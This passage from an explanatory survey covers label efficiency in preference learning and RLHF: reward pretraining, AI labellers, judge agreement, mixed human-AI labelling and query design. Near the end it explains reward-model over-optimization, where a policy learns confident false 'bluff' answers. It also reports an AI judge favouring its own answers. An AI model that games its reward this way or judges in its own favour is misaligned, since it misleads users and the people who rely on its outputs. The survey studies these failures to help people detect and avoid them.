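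The twentyfold saving applies only to the new task. The simulator's known rewards supplied the labels for the ten earlier tasks, but a developer without such rewards would have to pay for labels or derive them from existing policies. The researchers also transferred policies trained in simulation to a physical arm. When the arm had to reach an unmarked target, it finished about 6 centimetres away on average with the pretrained method and 10 to 13 centimetres away with PEBBLE.

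Another approach adapts the policy instead of the reward model. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, pretrain a policy on many tasks and then use comparisons to identify a new task. Their method picks queries for information gain and tolerates some wrong answers. Hejna and Sadigh expect policy adaptation to need more queries, because reinforcement learning is harder than fitting a reward model.

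### Adapting to a new person

For language models, the new task can be a person with unusual tastes. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each person as a separate task for meta-learning. They score a response with

reward = w₁ × first shared score + w₂ × second shared score

and adapt only the two weights to each new person. The functions that produce the shared scores come from other people's labels.

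The benefits were small. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, where each new person supplied about three conversations for adaptation, the method's accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for a single model for everyone built on the same features. For people who judged summaries and supplied 50 labels each, the method scored 69.0% and the single model 67.8%. Personalisation helped only with meta-learning, since fitting each person's weights without it gave 63.1% on the conversations, below the single model.

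For the tenth of people whom the method served worst, accuracy on the conversations was 37.9%, well below guessing. These people may have unusual preferences, but the low accuracy could also be chance. If everyone had a true accuracy of 65% and only ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. A developer would need more test labels per person to tell which explanation is right.

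Two later methods avoid retraining the whole model for each person. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, a 2026 paper, a network infers a person's reward directly from a few example comparisons in its input. When the examples contained only the raters' choices, a standard network stayed biased even when given more of them. Adding each rater's response time let it adapt to unfamiliar kinds of preference, probably because a quick answer suggests a large difference in quality.

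*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) proposes fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, using 10 to 500 labelled pairs. The method relies on the model's middle layers already separating preferred responses from rejected ones. If a new person's preferences depend on something those layers don't represent, a linear probe can't learn them.

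### What a head start costs

Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed by making some conclusions easier to reach than others, but it increases the number needed when the new raters want something else. Suppose, as a simplification, that pretraining has the same effect as 1,000 earlier labels, of which 80% favoured the longer response. The new raters favour the longer response only 40% of the time. If every label counts equally, they have to supply more than 3,000 labels before the majority favours the shorter response. Without the earlier labels, a majority of 100 new ones would favour the shorter response about 97% of the time.

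Giving the new labels more weight reduces the harm from wrong pretraining, but it also reduces the benefit when the pretraining was right. Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task very unlike the earlier ones, training a reward model from scratch would work better than adapting theirs. They saw a milder form of the problem when people taught a robot arm to close a door. Pretraining steered the arm towards grasping the handle first, although it could have closed the door by slamming into it. PEBBLE, which lacked this bias, made real progress on this task but failed completely at closing a window.

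The starting point can also determine which behaviour the labels reinforce. Ziegler and colleagues trained two kinds of policy to summarise, with 60,000 labels each. One started from GPT-2, and the other from a version that had first learned to imitate human summaries. After training, the policy that started from GPT-2 copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, compared with 6% and 30% for the other.

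GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and its copied summaries were accurate, so the labels reinforced a habit it already had. Copying kept summaries truthful. The copying policy made only claims that the post supported in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries, compared with 11 of 30 for the other policy. But raters also preferred the copying policy's summaries to ones written by people, and the researchers suspect that some raters were checking for copied text as a shortcut. More labels of this kind would have strengthened the copying.

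Training on forum votes may leave similar traces. After training on 800,000 labels, Wang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model selected responses that scored 51.0 on AlpacaEval if it had first been trained on the votes and 53.2 if it had not. The scores were almost equal after correction for length, which suggests that the model had kept the votes' weaker preference for long responses. The evidence is thin because the 72-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern.

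Pretraining can also make a reward model's uncertainty harder to estimate. As Gleave and Irving suspected, ensemble members that share a pretrained model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that no more labels are needed. A safer check is to train two reward models on the same new labels, one with preference pretraining and one without, and compare them on pairs where the new raters are likely to disagree with the old ones.

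## How many human labels can a language model's judgement replace?

A developer can also prompt a language model, instead of a human rater, to choose between two responses. The model's choice is an AI label. Since AI labels cost about a hundredth as much as human ones, they could be much less reliable and still be good value. How many human labels they replace depends on how often they are wrong, but even more on whether their mistakes follow a pattern.

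### How a language model labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 language models as labellers. Their prompt first described the task and what makes a response good, then gave the text, the two candidates and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one.

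The order of the candidates affects the model's answer. When the researchers swapped the two summaries in each pair, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The program therefore queries the model twice, once in each order, and averages the results. If the model gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 70% for A. A model that always gave 80% to the first candidate, regardless of its content, would produce a label of 50%, which favours neither.

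The reward model trains on this soft label directly. With a label of 70%, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 points above B. A hard label, which records only that A won, would keep pushing the scores further apart.

The wording of the prompt matters less than the size of the model. When judging summaries with a basic prompt, a larger model agreed with the human label 76.1% of the time. Giving it detailed instructions and asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing raised agreement to 78.0%. With that longer prompt, the smallest model agreed only 62.7% of the time. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

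### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels about harmlessness with AI labels, the first such replacement on a large scale. They wrote 16 principles for judging which of two responses is less harmful. One is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. They first trained a policy on its own harmful responses after a model had criticised and rewritten them according to similar principles. The policy then wrote pairs of responses, and a language model judged each pair by a randomly chosen principle. They trained the reward model on 182,831 AI labels about harmlessness and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness.

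Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned before answering, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by forcing them to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Crowdworkers found the policy trained on AI labels for harmlessness less harmful than one trained on human labels. This is weak evidence that AI labels are more accurate, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a response that explains its objection over one that dodges the question, while the older human labels had probably rewarded dodging. But the result does show that developers who change their minds about what they want can rewrite a few sentences of the labelling model's instructions instead of collecting new human labels.

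Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, used each to train a policy, and had people judge the results:

| Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against starting model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless responses | 64% | 76% | 88% |

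The two summarisation policies also tied when people compared them directly. The summary dataset has about 92,000 comparisons, so by this measure each AI label replaced one human label.

Comparing the reward models' accuracy leads to a very different estimate. On held-out human labels for summaries, the model trained on human labels was 79.3% accurate and the one trained on AI labels was 74.2% accurate. On the summarisation curve from the OpenAI project, a gap of 5.1 points corresponds to more than four doublings of the number of labels, so fewer than 4,000 human labels would have matched the 92,000 AI labels. This estimate probably undervalues the AI labels, because the raters who labelled the test set also labelled the training data for the model trained on human labels.

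Training on human and model labels together did no better than training on human labels alone. This is weak evidence against combining them, because even 92,000 flawless extra labels would only double the dataset, which would raise accuracy by about one point.

### Rewards for games and robots

A language model can judge an agent's behaviour if something describes it in words. The dungeon game NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as a report that the player has killed a monster. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarise what it knew about the game, then compare pairs of these messages. Llama 2 could decline to choose, which counted as a tie. A small reward model then learned from these AI labels to score messages, without any human labels.

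The policy's reward for a message is

reward = score / (number of times the message has appeared in this game)^β

and zero if the score is below a threshold. The threshold removes some of the noise from the language model's mistakes, and the division stops the policy from collecting the same reward over and over.

Policies trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher game score than policies trained on the game score itself. On two tasks that involve reaching deeper levels of the dungeon, training on the game's own reward never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress. The hardest task was to find a character called the oracle. Policies trained on both Motif's reward and the game's reward found the oracle about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

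These results used no human labels, but they depended on other human input. NetHack's designers wrote the messages. The messages in the comparisons came from policies trained on the game score, so the score influenced which events Llama 2 compared. The game is also well known, so the training data of a language model trained on internet text probably includes a lot of advice about it.

Because robots' camera images have no captions, *RL-VLM-F* (2024) uses a vision-language model, such as Gemini or GPT-4 Vision, which accepts pictures as well as text. The model receives two images and a written goal, which replaces human labels. It first describes how well each image achieves the goal, then turns that description into a label in response to a second prompt. The method probably works better for tasks where a single picture shows progress, such as moving an object to a target, than for tasks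 that depend on how smoothly the robot moves.

An older approach rewards the policy when an image matches the task description, but these rewards are often noisy and inconsistent, according to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025). The method in that paper trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preference comparisons, without a reward model.

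### How well judges agree with people

The usual reference for ordinary chat is a 2023 study. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites its finding that strong AI judges agreed with people over 80% of the time. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people in that study agreed with one another 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them.

Newer measurements vary by field. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports that in dementia-care conversations, an AI judge matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs. For literature surveys, *DeepSurvey* (2026) compared an all-human panel with one where an AI judge replaced one person. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for the all-human panel and 0.64 with the AI judge.

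Like a reward model, an AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that, on reports written by AI research agents, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the difference could be chance.

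Ratings of management advice give stronger evidence. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average of 16 experts, while the experts' correlation with one another averaged 0.16. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the judge's advantage, because an average of 16 people is much less noisy than one person. Given correlations of 0.16 between individuals, a typical expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of 16 others, which is still far below the judge's 0.72.

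Results from other fields may not carry over to medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared AI tools on real clinical questions. AI judges usually agreed with them about which tool was best but not about the rest of the ranking. The rank correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. The AI judges also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did, which would make their soft labels too confident.

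Language model judges can prefer their own writing and tend to favour long answers, and swapping the order of the candidates doesn't remove these biases. Repeating the question doesn't ensure agreement with people either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with people's.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of seven independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would be right 87% of the time. However, *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that for advertisements inside chatbot responses, a vote among eight AI judges predicted people's choices less well than a single eight-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

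More specific criteria can help, within limits. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared AI judges with one another. When the judges read each pair once, they agreed on 77% of overall preferences and 81% of verdicts about 20 attributes they could judge reliably. Across all 87 attributes, they agreed no more often than on overall preferences.

### What $1,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $1,000. Human labels cost $1 and are right 75% of the time, while AI labels cost one cent and are right 70% of the time. If all mistakes are random, the rule for noisy labels gives

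| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of each, in error-free labels | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total value | 250 | 16,000 |

An AI label provides about two thirds as much information as a human label and costs a hundredth as much, so the same money buys 64 times as much information. AI labels would still provide more information for the same money if they were right only 53% of the time.

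Now suppose that the AI judge's mistakes are all of one kind. In the 30% of pairs that are about medicine, careful raters want the more cautious answer, but the judge always picks the more confident one. It is right on all the other pairs. Its labels are still 70% correct, but all 30,000 of its medical labels are wrong. The reward model will learn to prefer overconfident medical answers, and more labels from this judge will reinforce that preference.

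About 300 of the 1,000 human labels are medical, and 225 of those are right, so a reward model can learn the correct preference from them. If the developer adds the human labels to the AI labels, the 225 correct medical labels are outnumbered by 30,075 wrong ones. Each human label would need more than 200 times the weight of an AI label for the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

Even a slight bias can cancel the advantage of having more AI labels. Suppose the developer spends the whole budget on either 1,000 human labels or 100,000 AI labels to estimate how often careful raters prefer a bulleted list to an equally good paragraph, and the true figure is near 50%. After correction for random mistakes, the estimate from human labels would typically be off by 3.2 percentage points, and the estimate from AI labels by 0.4. If the AI judge is also biased towards bullets by just over three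 points, its estimate is no better than the one from unbiased human labels.

An overall agreement rate can't distinguish random AI mistakes from mistakes confined to medicine. If the raters' mistakes are random, the AI labels match the human ones 60% of the time in both cases. Within each subject, random AI mistakes still give 60% agreement, while mistakes confined to medicine give 25% on medicine and 75% elsewhere. About 100 human labels on each subject would be enough to tell these cases apart.

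A developer who finds the bias can spend $700 on human labels for medical pairs and $300 on AI labels for the rest. The reward model then gets 700 human labels on medicine instead of 300, plus 30,000 correct AI labels on other subjects. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 method that combines many biased AI labels with a few human ones and is guaranteed to recover people's preferences if its assumptions hold.

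### Keeping people for the pairs where they matter

In practice nobody tells the developer which pairs the AI judge gets wrong, so a mixed scheme needs a way to find them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for likely mistakes in a set of AI labels and correct them. The project behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the AI judges human-labelled examples to follow. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, let the policy label the pairs it seems sure about and send others to an outside labeller. The schemes report their results on different measures:

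| Scheme | Human share | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLTHF, Anthropic's chat data | 6% of 161,000 labels | 55.7% win rate with all the human labels | 58.1% |
| RLTHF, summaries | 7% of 93,000 labels | 60.2% win rate with all the human labels | 62.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Under 2% of 26 million pairs | Average of 73.8 on seven tests for the best earlier open reward model | 85.8 |
| CoAct, Llama3-8B on school mathematics | None; GPT-5 answered 1,200 queries | 34.6% correct with random queries | 43.6% |

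RLTHF has GPT-4o label every pair and trains a reward model on those labels. It then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. Where the reward model confidently contradicts a label, the label is probably an isolated mistake, and RLTHF flips it. People label the pairs next to these in the ranking, where mistakes are still common. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with strong support, but not on the doubtful ones. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

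On Anthropic's data, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, while the same number of human labels on random pairs added only about one point. Choosing the right pairs doesn't explain that difference by itself. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the targeted human labels but without the repetition and filtering, accuracy reached only 75.8%. The random baseline, as described, also lacked repetition and filtering, so it might have done much better with both.

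The 6% figure also leaves out many human labels that the experiment relied on. The researchers derived the "human" corrections from existing labels instead of collecting new ones. They trained a reward model on the complete set of original human labels, flipped the 25% of labels that it disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth. The corrections were therefore unusually clean and easy for another reward model to learn. Real raters answering the same queries would make mistakes, so they would probably need to supply more than 6% of the labels.

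Skywork-Reward-V2 began with public preference data, much of it labelled by language models. In each of eight rounds, the method found pairs that the current reward model got wrong and retrieved similar pairs from the public pool. A group of language models labelled each retrieved pair, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Afterwards, two reward models and the language models filtered tens of millions of further pairs without human help.

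The researchers say people checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The number may have been much smaller, since 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Neither figure includes the human labels already in the public data.

Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The researchers had not used the strongest reasoning models on a large scale, so current judges might do better. But human annotators also added only 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and the two responses. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what to look for, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well.

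The researchers also relabelled their human-checked data in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the original labels had used AI tools, which favours the combined methods. Even so, language models alone fell furthest behind people on subjective pairs, where a developer has no other way to check the answer.

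CoAct applies to questions with definite answers. The policy answers each question eight times, and CoAct labels a response with the most common answer as better than one with the rarest. It trains on this label if the most common answer appears often enough. In each of four rounds, CoAct sends 300 other pairs to the outside labeller. Some are the pairs on which the policy's answers varied most. To catch errors that the policy makes consistently, CoAct also sends pairs on which the answers were consistent but the question is unlike those the policy has already answered correctly. On school mathematics, 83% of these consistent pairs were mislabelled, so the selection is good at finding such errors.

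The policy's own labels improved its results. Llama3-8B scored 36.4% on school mathematics with only the outside labels, 41.2% with its own labels added, and 43.6% when it also wrote new questions. The researchers report a lead of four to eight points over the best rival method, but their final results show leads of 0.3 to 4.8 points across two models and three sets of questions.

The outside labeller was GPT-5 with the correct answers in its prompt, and it did about equally well without them. CoAct's results are therefore evidence that a few good labels can support many cheap ones in mathematics and physics. They show little about how the method would do with human raters on matters of taste, where the most common answer isn't necessarily the best.

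### Does the human work disappear or move?

On individual tasks, using a language model's judgement does save human labels. Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with 16 principles and a few worked examples. PaLM 2 supplied useful labels for summaries without being trained specifically for that task. Bai and colleagues add that a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise.

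The objection is that people did the work earlier or in another form. PaLM 2 had already learned to follow instructions. For the judge that reasoned before answering, Anthropic used a model trained on human labels for helpfulness. Someone also has to write the criteria, and a badly worded principle can affect thousands of labels, while a careless rater affects only their own. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that they aim to make human supervision more efficient rather than to remove it.

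Which side is right depends on how familiar the task is to the model. A general language model can already predict fairly well what people want in summaries and harmless responses. For advertisements in chatbot responses, training on human preferences added something that a panel of eight untrained judges could not supply, and in the Skywork project the AI judges performed best with human examples.

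A judge also saves more labels the more tasks it is reused on. If training it takes 100,000 human labels and each new task would otherwise need 50,000, the judge has used more labels than it has saved after one task and breaks even after two. After twenty tasks, it has saved a net 900,000 labels, minus any that people provide to check its labels for each task.

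## Are the most informative questions harder for people to answer?

A label count gives every query the same weight, but some queries take a person much longer to answer than others. An acquisition function that favours unpredictable answers will often pick near-ties, pairs that the rater finds almost equally good. People take longer over near-ties and answer them less consistently.

### How long a choice takes

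Psychologists often model a choice as a build-up of noisy evidence, which ends when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. A large difference in quality gets there quickly. In a simple version called the EZ diffusion model, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time is proportional to

tanh(gap / 2) / (gap / 2)

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this model to learn from the time a rater takes as well as from the choice. The last column of the table shows how much more information a label then provides about a linear reward, according to their formulas, if every pair has the same gap:

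| Score gap | Better item wins | Decision time, relative to a tie | Information with time, relative to the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.39 | 15 |

When one item is clearly better, nearly everyone picks it, whether their preference is moderate or very strong. Response times distinguish the two, so they help most on the easy pairs that many acquisition functions avoid.

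For a reward with a single weight, the most informative pair per label is one where the rater picks the better item about 92% of the time. The most informative pair per second of decision time is slightly easier, with the rater picking the better item about 95% of the time.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) limits total time instead of the number of queries, so slower answers leave time for fewer questions. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, a program that used response times identified the best option more reliably than one that used only choices.

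These gains depend on the diffusion model being right. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data. The model's decision time also excludes the time needed to take in the two options. For long texts, reading may take most of the time, so a slow answer may only mean that the responses were long.

### Asking easy questions

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show that volume removal can favour questions nobody can answer. They prove that a query comparing two identical clips gets the highest possible score. Programs that use volume removal often ask better questions only because their search stops before finding that query.

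Their example resembles the merging speeds described earlier. If a robot's owner might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal selects a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. Mutual information subtracts the owner's uncertainty about the answer, so it avoids that comparison. Suppose a speed loses one point for every metre per second it differs from the owner's favourite. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 then provides 0.007 bits of information, while comparing 3 with 7 provides about 0.7, about a hundred times as much.

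In all four simulated tasks, choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning of the reward than the other rule did. The researchers then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants for simulated driving and ball-tossing and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. In all three tasks, participants rated the questions chosen by mutual information as easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The study measured ease by ratings, so it doesn't show how much time the easier questions saved.

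Mutual information avoids near-ties only if the program's model of the rater is accurate. If the model wrongly assigns 50 points to each metre per second, it predicts that the owner will tell 4.9 from 5.1 almost perfectly. Both questions then score nearly one bit, so the score no longer favours the easy one. An overconfident model also makes the program update too far on each answer. Suppose the model predicts that a rater will be right 90% of the time, but the rater is right only 60% of the time. The program calculates that a question distinguishing two equally likely reward functions will provide 0.53 bits, but the answer provides only 0.03. In 40% of cases, the answer will lead the program to assign 90% probability to the wrong reward function.

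Offering an "about equal" answer reduced wrong answers in the simulations. Bıyık and colleagues also let the designer assign a penalty to each query, such as the time it takes to answer. The program subtracts this penalty from the query's information gain and stops when no remaining query has a gain larger than its penalty. If the penalty is based on time, the designer has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

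### Simulated raters that make mistakes

Most robot experiments use a simulated rater that never errs, which hides the cost of hard questions. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated raters:

- The oracle always prefers the clip with the higher total reward.
- The stochastic rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs most often on near-ties.
- The mistaken rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the pair.
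- The skipping rater declines to answer when neither clip earns enough reward.
- The tying rater calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.
- The short-sighted rater gives each step 10% less weight than the next. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the weight.

PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did fairly well on two walking robots and two robot arm tasks when the rater was an oracle, skipped some queries or declared ties. They often did poorly when the rater made mistakes or chose stochastically. On the four-legged Quadruped, skipped queries and ties led to better policies than the oracle's forced choices.

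The researchers also compared rules for choosing PEBBLE's queries on Quadruped. They scored each policy by its true reward relative to that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. Ensemble disagreement and uncertainty sampling did best, in line with the original PEBBLE tests on this robot. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random selection and took longer to compute.

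The tying rater declared more ties on questions chosen by the two uncertainty rules than on those chosen by the other rules, yet the uncertainty rules still produced better policies. This is weaker evidence against easy questions than it seems, because this rater's ties are always truthful. Each tie correctly teaches the reward model to give two clips similar scores, whereas a person forced to choose between the same clips would give a nearly random answer. None of the six raters slows down on hard pairs, so the benchmark can't show whether the uncertainty rules would save a person any time.

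There is little recent evidence from people, and it is less favourable to choosing queries. In Zhou and Biyik's 2026 test with crowdworkers' labels, described earlier, chosen queries did no better than random ones.

### Getting more from each interaction

Ranking several options provides more information than picking the best one. A ranking of three has six possible results and can carry up to 2.6 bits, while a choice of the best of five can carry up to 2.3. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) found with simulated users that a program learned as much from rankings of three options as from choices of the best of five, and more from rankings of five. Each ranking counts as one query, but a person may have to make several comparisons to produce it, and the simulations did not measure that effort.

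The same project shows that asking fewer queries may not save a proportionate amount of time. In simulation, a program that started from one demonstration and asked 10 queries did as well as one that asked 20 to 35 queries without a demonstration. Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm both with one demonstration and 15 pairwise queries and with five demonstrations alone. They preferred the results of the method with queries but did not find it significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or about 11 minutes for all 15, and several participants complained about the wait.

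Asking for reasons can make a comparison more informative. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people choose between mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour and smell. Some participants also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and others did that and also described which features mattered. The program treated any feature left out of the description as irrelevant, so it could swap the two mushrooms' values for that feature and keep the same label. If a description mentions two of the six features, the other four can be swapped in 15 combinations, so one answer can produce up to 15 extra training pairs.

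The study had 36 participants, 12 for each type of query, and each answered 30 queries. The full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than plain choices did, especially when only one feature mattered. Participants who compared features without describing them took significantly longer than those who made plain choices, but participants who also described them did not. It would be surprising if describing features saved time, and with 12 people per group the study would often miss a difference of less than about one standard deviation.

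The participants also received the reward function they were supposed to follow, so they knew exactly which features mattered. People may find their own tastes harder to explain. The time an explanation takes also depends on its form. In the studies described earlier, marking passages added little time, while explaining judgements aloud added a lot.

Judging groups of clips instead of pairs can produce more labels per minute. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that sorts clips into clusters of similar behaviour. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If the groups have three and five clips, the program converts the answer into five labelled pairs. Using all 15 possible pairs often led to policies that stopped improving too early.

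Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move forward:

| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given in 21 minutes | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The rule for noisy labels implies that the groups supplied about twice as much information in the same time. This holds only if the labels were independent, but each judgement produced several labels. Groups gave the better policy for seven of the ten participants, though the difference in policies was not statistically significant. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding, which might reduce its advantage over a full working day.

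Simulations by the same researchers suggest that a label from a group comparison can be less useful than one from a pairwise comparison. When groups were chosen by ensemble disagreement and every method had the same number of labels, group comparisons produced worse policies than pairwise comparisons. Groups chosen by a simulated user who explored the clips did better, but that user chose them knowing the true rewards.

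### When raters disagree

Raters can also split evenly on a pair because they want different things. Suppose half strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer detailed ones. Each person finds the choice easy, but the pooled labels split 50-50, just as they would for a near-tie. Uncertainty sampling gives both kinds of pair the highest possible score and will keep requesting labels for them.

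Mutual information and ensemble disagreement should eventually drop such a pair, once there is enough data to show that raters split evenly. But a single reward model can then only give the two answers equal scores, which matches neither group's preference. If 60% of raters prefer short answers, the model learns to score short answers 0.4 points higher. A policy trained hard on that score may write short answers for everyone.

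Asking the same person twice, or timing the answers, could distinguish strong disagreement between people from near-ties. People who strongly disagree should each answer quickly and consistently, while people facing a near-tie should answer slowly and change their minds. Sawarni and colleagues don't use response times this way because they assume all raters share one reward function.

Liu and colleagues argue that a developer has to decide what to estimate before choosing a more complex model. The target could be an average over everyone, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that no group strongly dislikes. Collecting more labels on contested pairs can measure the disagreement more precisely, but the developer still has to choose the target.

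### Choosing who answers

Some methods choose the rater as well as the pair. Liu and colleagues describe several that give each rater j a reliability β:

P(A preferred to B by rater j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βⱼ × score gap))

A rater with a high β nearly always picks the item with the higher score, even when the gap is small. The information that one answer provides about the gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability above. For an ordinary rater with a β of 1 and an expert with a β of 3, this gives:

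| True score gap | Ordinary rater | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

The expert's answer is eight times as informative as the ordinary rater's on the near-tie. On the clear pair, the ordinary rater's answer is about 40 times as informative, because the expert almost always gives the same answer and so reveals little about the size of the gap. If the expert costs ten times as much per label, the ordinary rater provides more information per dollar even on the near-tie.

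A rater can also be reliable on one subject and careless on another. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 method that accounts for this by letting reliability vary with the type of conversation. It uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the rater together.

Choosing raters by reliability is risky when they want different things. If a program estimates β from how often a rater's choices match the shared reward model, someone who consistently holds a minority view will look unreliable. The program will then ask that person less often, and the reward model will move further towards the majority. A developer can limit this by setting a minimum number of labels for each group of raters, or by fitting separate reward models before judging anyone's reliability.

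## What happens when a policy is trained on a reward model learned from few labels?

Training moves a policy toward responses that its reward model scores highly. A reward model learned from few labels scores some responses far too highly, and the policy tends to learn to produce them. Past a certain point, further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

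### How the search finds the errors

Suppose a chatbot writes four kinds of answer. A bluff is a confident, detailed answer that is false.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 2 |
| Vague | 14% | 1 |
| Off-topic | 14% | 0 |
| Bluff | 2% | −1 |

Reward model X wrongly ranks off-topic answers above vague ones. Reward model Y wrongly ranks bluffs above everything else. Each ranks all other pairs correctly. The two mistakes affect equally many pairs, so both models have the same accuracy, 92%, on random pairs of answers of different kinds.

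Now let the chatbot write several candidate answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The average true score of the returned answers is

| Candidates per prompt | Reward model X | Reward model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 1.76 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 2.00 | −0.18 |

With Y, a second candidate helps because it often supplies a correct answer when the other is vague or off-topic. But 64 candidates include at least one bluff 73% of the time, and Y always picks a bluff when there is one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes bluffs more likely each time one earns a high score.

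A small label budget makes a mistake like Y's more likely. Only about 4% of random pairs compare a bluff with something else, so 50 labels would include about two such pairs, and a careless rater could get both wrong. The Pong policies that never learned to score had a related problem, because their reward model was trained only on early play.

Random errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if true quality and the errors both follow normal distributions and are independent, the share of any gain in score that is real is

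real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of errors)

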